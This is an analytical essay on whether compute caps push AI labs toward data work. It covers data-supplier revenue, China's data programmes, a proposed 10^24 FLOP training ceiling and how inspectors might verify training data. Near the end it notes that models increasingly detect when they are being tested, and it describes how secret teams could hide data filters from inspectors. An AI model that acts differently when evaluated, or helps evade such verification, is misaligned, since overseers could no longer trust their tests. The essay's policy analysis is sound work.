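Spending on data has grown quickly, but much of the money comes from the companies with the most compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments. Surge AI, which sells human-written examples and ratings, had revenue of more than $1 billion in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Surge's competitor Scale AI was probably of similar size.

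Mercor, an American company, hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write training data and grade models' answers. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to Qiezi's (2026) Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

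| Payment for data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Surge AI's revenue, August 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Mercor's revenue at June 2026 rate | $2 billion a year |
| OpenAI's licence for News Corp's journalism | Over $250 million over five years |
| Google's licence for Reddit's posts | $60 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith's licence to OpenAI | $16 million a year |

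The licence figures come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's catalogue of deals from 2020 to 2025. At its June rate, Mercor earned in ten days about as much as News Corp receives from OpenAI in a year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its services. Even so, it suggests labs now spend far more on commissioning new data than on some of the largest licences for existing text.

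Many people have moved into this work, though few of them are AI researchers. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At June's revenue rate, that would be $1.3 billion a year, enough to employ about 6,700 people full-time at $100 an hour. This total excludes what labs spend on their own data staff and on compute to generate synthetic text.

Money is also going into RL environments. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. In the company's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody runs Mercor, so he has an interest in saying this. His explanation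 doesn't involve a shortage of chips.

The main problem with the claim that scarce compute drives work on data is that OpenAI and Anthropic raised their data spending while they were rapidly adding compute and faced no cap on it. They had other reasons to spend more on data. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks, models have already learned much of what they can from ordinary web text, and customers want models that can do professional work.

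More compute can increase the demand for data, an example of Acemoglu's market-size effect. A lab that can run ten times as much reinforcement learning needs more environments to train its models in, and each good environment is worth more because it improves a model that earns more money. If this effect is strong, a cap on compute would reduce spending on data, because the lab would have less compute to use the data with and less revenue to pay for it.

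### China's programmes and its data market

China's government has promoted training data while the country's companies lack chips, but the chip shortage may not be the reason. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as a response to a shortage of good Chinese text. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and English for about 49%.

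Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share their data with outside developers, and some publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their work. China would have these problems even with unlimited chips. The choice of industries also suggests that the government wants AI for factories and hospitals, which would need specialised data however much compute was available. Export controls may have made the plan more urgent, but the plan's existence isn't evidence that they caused it.

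Private spending on data appears to be much smaller in China than in the United States. According to Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, a Chinese counterpart to Surge AI reached that valuation on only $30 million in orders. Mercor's annual rate in June was about 67 times the value of those orders, while the gap in compute spending appears to be only roughly tenfold. If these figures were representative, Chinese labs would be spending less on bought data relative to compute than American labs, the opposite of what the scarcity argument implies.

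These figures may well not be representative, because they describe only one supplier in each country and orders aren't the same as annual revenue. Chinese labs may pay lower wages, build more of their data themselves, or have got some of it cheaply by distilling American models. Chinese demand may also grow soon. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, as Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

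### A comparison that could isolate scarcity

To find the effect of scarcity, one would compare how compute-poor and compute-rich labs changed over the same years:

Effect of scarcity = (P₂ − P₁) − (R₂ − R₁)

P is the share of research effort that compute-poor labs devote to data, R is the same share at compute-rich labs, and the numbers mark the periods before and after the shortage began. Suppose the share rose from 20% to 45% at compute-poor labs and from 20% to 35% at compute-rich ones. If the labs were otherwise alike, 15 points of the rise at compute-poor labs would reflect causes that affected everyone, such as reinforcement learning, and scarcity could account for at most the other 10.

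The ratio of data spending to compute spending would be a misleading measure of whether labs have shifted toward data. A lab that spends $100 million on data and $1 billion on compute has a ratio of 10%. If a cap halves its compute spending, the ratio doubles to 20%, even though the lab spends no more on data. A better measure would be the share of the lab's researchers, outside purchases and experimental compute that goes to data rather than to architecture, training methods or chip-level efficiency. A rise in that share would mean the lab had changed its priorities.

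Public figures on supplier revenue show that rich labs now spend heavily on data, but not how that compares with their spending on other research. For the Chinese labs, the evidence is weak for the period before the shortage. Whitfill and Wu's data on DeepSeek start in 2023, after the first export controls, so the data can't show how the lab's priorities changed when the controls began.

Counts of research papers could help if someone sorted them by topic and by how much compute the researchers had. Jin and colleagues' study of Chinese research is a partial substitute. In it, the topics that gained emphasis after 2022 were not mainly about data. But paper counts have the same weakness as patents.

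Besides having less access to chips, Chinese labs also differ from American ones in language, wages and use of distillation. Including compute-poor developers outside China in the comparison would help separate these causes. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, has far less compute than OpenAI but works mainly in English and can legally buy American chips. If such developers and the Chinese labs both moved toward data faster than compute-rich labs did, scarce compute would be a more likely cause than anything specific to China.

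The American rule of November 2026 on overseas computing power may allow a better test of whether scarce compute pushes effort toward data, because this time the labs have a record from before the restriction. The rule should hurt labs that rent many chips abroad more than those that rely on chips in China. If scarcity has this effect, the labs that rent abroad should move more of their staff and experiments into data work during 2027 than the other Chinese labs do. The test would still need internal company figures, and the simultaneous crackdown on distillation could also push the same labs toward making their own data.

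## How would a global cap differ, and could its designers limit the shift?

Chinese labs under export controls have been able to learn from the models of American companies, which kept adding chips. A global cap would hold back every developer at once, so the Chinese labs' experience is only a partial guide. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would cap each training run at 10^24 FLOP, is detailed enough to show what would change.

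### When every developer is capped

Under a global cap, nobody could train new models far above the limit, so nobody could distil them. In the long run, this would weaken the incentive to use synthetic data, because a teacher model's mistakes and gaps carry over into what it writes from scratch. It would strengthen the incentive to use other kinds of data, such as experts' worked solutions and tasks that a program can check.

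Existing models could still generate training data for some years after a cap stopped stronger ones from being built, which would increase the incentive to use synthetic data. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, and they estimate that between 50 and 100 had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so no government could recall them. The draft also defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so using a model to generate text wouldn't count toward the ceiling. A new model limited to 10^24 FLOP could be trained on the output of 2025's frontier models, which used 10 to 100 times as much computation in training.

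The draft would also allow further training of old models, in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, such a run could cover about 340 billion tokens, equal to 1% of its pretraining data. Developers who can add so little data have a strong reason to choose it well, so this may be where a global cap would most strongly push research toward better data.

A limit on experiments would weaken the push toward data research, because that research needs trial runs. A lab under export controls can try to rent chips abroad, but a global limit on chips would remove that option. A ceiling on the compute used in each run would restrict experiments much less. Each ablation by Niklaus and colleagues typically took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or five hours on 16 H100s running at half speed. A cluster of 16 H100s is the largest the draft allows outside monitored facilities, and it could run about 1,700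 such trials a year. Methods that only show their benefit at large scale need bigger trials, so tight limits on experiments would probably hurt research on those methods more than research on data.

AI systems could also run the experiments themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones that automated researchers could find by changing the data, training a model and seeing how it performs. This makes a shift toward data more likely, provided there is compute for the trials. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. But in a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may make limited progress if they can't divide, coordinate and recombine their work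 well. Data trials are easy to divide because each filter can be tested separately, but the resulting changes still have to work together in one data mixture.

Total research effort could shrink even as data's share of it grows. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, the effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If data's share then doubled from 20% to 40% while total effort fell to a tenth, work on data would shrink by four-fifths. A cap without research restrictions would leave many more people doing this research.

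### A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for five years

Suppose governments fix the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP for five years. Patel and Han's small pretraining runs suggest that better data raises efficiency by a factor of 1.51 a year. At that rate, a run at the ceiling would have about 8 times (1.51^5) as much effective compute after five years as at the start. If the cap drew in enough researchers to make two years' progress every year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 2.28 (1.51²) a year, or about 62 over five years. All software progress combined, at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, would multiply effective compute by 243 over the same period.

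The table shows how far the ceiling would have to fall to cancel each gain. The last row uses the best guess for all software progress from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities partly because a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years on that many chips with 8-bit arithmetic. The last column gives the limit that would preserve this delay despite each gain.

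| Source of gains | Gain per year | Effective compute after five years | Ceiling needed to cancel the gain | Yearly cut in the ceiling | Unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, at the measured rate | 1.51 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 34% | 2 |
| Data, at twice that pace | 2.28 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 56% | 0.26 |
| All software progress, lower rate | 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 67% | 0.07 |
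| All software progress, Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 10^29 | 10^19 | 90% | 0.0002 |

Governments might be able to enforce the cuts in the first row. In the third row, the ceiling is only a few times the compute used to train GPT-2, and the limit on unmonitored hardware is a fifteenth of one chip. No government could enforce the ceiling in the last row, which a single H100 running at half speed would reach in under six hours.

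These rates may not last. Patel and Han's figure mostly reflects better selection from a fixed stock of web text. But it leaves out synthetic and expert-written data, so the true rate could be higher. Doubling the number of researchers probably wouldn't double the pace, because the easiest improvements tend to come first.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. To cancel a jump of that size, governments would have to lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 with little warning.

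*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) quotes estimates of software progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. How soon they would need to do so depends on how far the cap is below the level of computing power at which models become dangerous. If the cap is a tenth of that level, software progress would use up the margin in about seven months at the highest rate and two years at the lowest. Data gains alone, at 1.51-fold a year, would take five and a half years.

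### Would scarce compute contain the gains?

Some researchers think a compute shortage would slow the gains as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic model of research, which without its constants looks like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E

A is the multiplier from better algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The model assumes that compute is the limiting factor in research, so it has no term for researchers.

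Suppose β is 1 and a global limit on chips freezes E. A then grows by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Software progress that starts at a threefold yearly rate would raise effective compute about 6.5 times in five years, instead of the 243 times that steady threefold growth would give. If the same model applied to data, gains that start at the measured rate would total about threefold instead of eightfold. The value of β is only illustrative. A limit on each training run, unlike a global limit on chips, would let E keep growing. The model would also fail if AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute.

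Forethought argues, in reply to Scher and colleagues, that a hard cap would work better than they expect and leave governments with less need to ban research, because part of the threefold yearly gain in efficiency depended on growing compute. It estimates that with constant compute, efficiency would double about every 13 months, which is a factor of about 25 over five years. Small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this argument, since their ablations alone accounted for less than tenfold of the estimated 22,000-fold gain.

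This reasoning applies better to architecture than to filtering, which tends to help most at small compute budgets. If Forethought is right, a cap would reduce overall progress but increase the share that comes from data. Forethought also admits that nobody knows how far the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale. Barnett concluded in an earlier study of past innovations that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

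### Lowering the ceiling and counting generated text

If models trained below the limit keep improving, the most direct response is to lower the limit. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would test these models to see whether they were becoming more capable. Its director could change the threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

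The main difficulty is enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022. If efficiency tripled each year, about 1,000 would have been enough in 2024, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters or cover small ones from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on monitored facilities and new chips to keep working as the threshold falls, though at a rising cost. Finding hidden chips would become unworkable first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings, employ few people and leave few records.

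A lower ceiling would also increase the incentive to improve data. A developer with a pool of 100 trillion tokens would need only the best 0.65% of them for a training run of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with the best 1.8% for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

Governments could also count the compute that developers use to generate training data, as the European Commission already does in some cases. This would mainly discourage the use of large teacher models, and it would be hard to enforce. Chips do the same kind of work when a model writes training data as when it answers customers, so inspectors would need to know what the text was for. They would have to monitor how people use AI, which is more intrusive than checking for training runs. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so developers could also generate the data on an unmonitored cluster.

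### Does Article VIII reach data?

Governments could instead restrict the research itself. Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification. Three of the four items it lists concern AI chip design, AI chip manufacturing, and ways of training outside monitored facilities. The other covers "improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the compute required.

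The technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

It is unclear whether this covers work on data. The draft's definitions list data curation and data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", alongside architectures and optimisers, but Article VIII doesn't use that defined term. A developer could therefore argue that the article excludes work on data. The notes support a broader reading, since Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train.

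Even the broad reading leaves out some work on data. A new way to filter web pages counts as a method, but 100,000 new problems written by mathematicians do not if developers train on them in the usual way. The article also covers only significant or dramatic gains, while a factor of 1.51 a year may come from many small ones. The technical body could redraw the boundaries, and repeating the defined term in Article VIII would remove the ambiguity about curation, but it would still be hard to treat a collection of good examples as forbidden research.

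Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would face a stricter test. Developers would submit all their training code and data in advance, and inspectors would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. But developers usually select and write their data before training begins. The training code then only has to read the finished files, so this check could miss a new data filter.

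The doctors, lawyers and programmers who could write training examples would also be hard to track. Scher and colleagues consider it feasible to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who can advance frontier AI, but far more people could write training examples.

### Checking the training data

Scher's catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms includes reviewing training data for prohibited improvements. Inspectors would first have to confirm that a developer trained on the files it handed over. Researchers have proposed methods for this, but Scher thinks the methods need more work before anyone can use them. Inspectors would then check the data against the rules. If the rules limited synthetic text, for example, inspectors could run software that detects it.

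Writing the rules may be harder. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may write it, or the subjects the data may cover. Scher also suggests limiting code to 5% of training tokens to stop models from learning to do AI research. Inspectors could measure all of these at least roughly, but none reflects how well a developer has chosen its data. A web page looks the same whichever filter selected it. To learn whether one dataset was better than another, inspectors would have to train models on both, which is the kind of experiment a ban would forbid.

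A limit on synthetic text couldn't be zero, because web pages already contain a lot of writing by AI, as DeepSeek acknowledged about V3's training data. The limit would also be hard to enforce accurately. Detection software that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing as AI-generated would flag 18 billion tokens in a corpus of 1.8 trillion human-written tokens.

Inspectors could also test finished models. If compute and training methods haven't changed but a new model is much more capable, better data is a likely explanation. Scher includes such tests but warns that researchers can't reliably predict what a training run will produce, and that models increasingly detect when they're being tested. A surprising result could therefore justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

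Secret projects would be even harder to catch. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study came from clusters so small that Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. A secret team that invents a better optimiser has to reveal its code to train on a large monitored cluster, while one that invents a better data filter can keep the code hidden and submit ordinary-looking text.

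### What a ban would cost

A ban on data research could do a lot of harm even if governments could enforce it. Developers can use the same techniques to find clear explanations for a general model and to find good medical text, and they filter their data to remove images of child sexual abuse. Verification might also depend on such research, since Scher mentions data filtering as a way to keep approved models from being good at AI research. Regulators could exempt useful work, but developers could then present general improvements as exempt work.

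A ban would also restrict what people may publish and teach. Scher and colleagues cite American law on nuclear weapons, which treats some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing ways to select text would probably be harder to defend, because many more people have ordinary uses for the knowledge. Scher also warns that people could misuse verification for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research.

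Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think letting efficiency keep rising would be worse. Ordinary people's computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor them. This argument is strong if all software progress continues at threefold a year, because the limit on unmonitored H100s would then have to fall from 16 to one in two and a half years. With data gains alone, at 1.51-fold a year, that fall would take almost seven years.

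Governments could therefore reasonably restrict research on architectures and distributed training, leave most data work free, and use regular tests and a falling cap to offset the gains from it. This would avoid the worst harms of a ban, but it would also push more researchers into data, because data would be the main legal way left to improve a model.

### Allowances that reward efficiency

Some proposals are meant to make developers more efficient. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for AI companies, modelled on carbon markets, to reduce pollution and help small companies compete. A regulator would give each company free allowances for the power it may use to run its models. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later.

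Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to show that companies would compute less. If each operation costs a, and k describes how quickly extra operations improve performance, the best number of operations is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

When a company can sell allowances at a price b per operation, every operation it performs also costs it a possible sale. The total cost rises to a + b, and the best number falls to

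x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and b equals a, for example, the company performs 29% fewer operations.

The model doesn't show that companies would do more research on efficiency, because k stays fixed. The allocation rule is a poor way to encourage better data. To set a company's allowances, the regulator would multiply its current number of operations by a benchmark for power per operation and an adjustment factor. This rewards companies for using chips that need less power per operation. Better data can reduce the number of operations a company needs, but performing fewer operations could reduce its later allowances.

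The proposal covers only the running of models, because Bornstein and Bedi think a general cap on compute for AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. It could still lead developers to improve their training data, since a small model trained on good data can often do the work of a larger one. But in their example of efficiency under pressure, DeepSeek, they credit the savings to the model's architecture rather than to better data.

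If governments extended the allowance market to training, a company could buy many allowances and use them all on one enormous run, which a safety cap is meant to prevent. A separate ceiling on each run would prevent this. Developers with the best data could then sell the allowances they no longer needed, so they would profit from the same gains in efficiency that force regulators to lower the ceiling.
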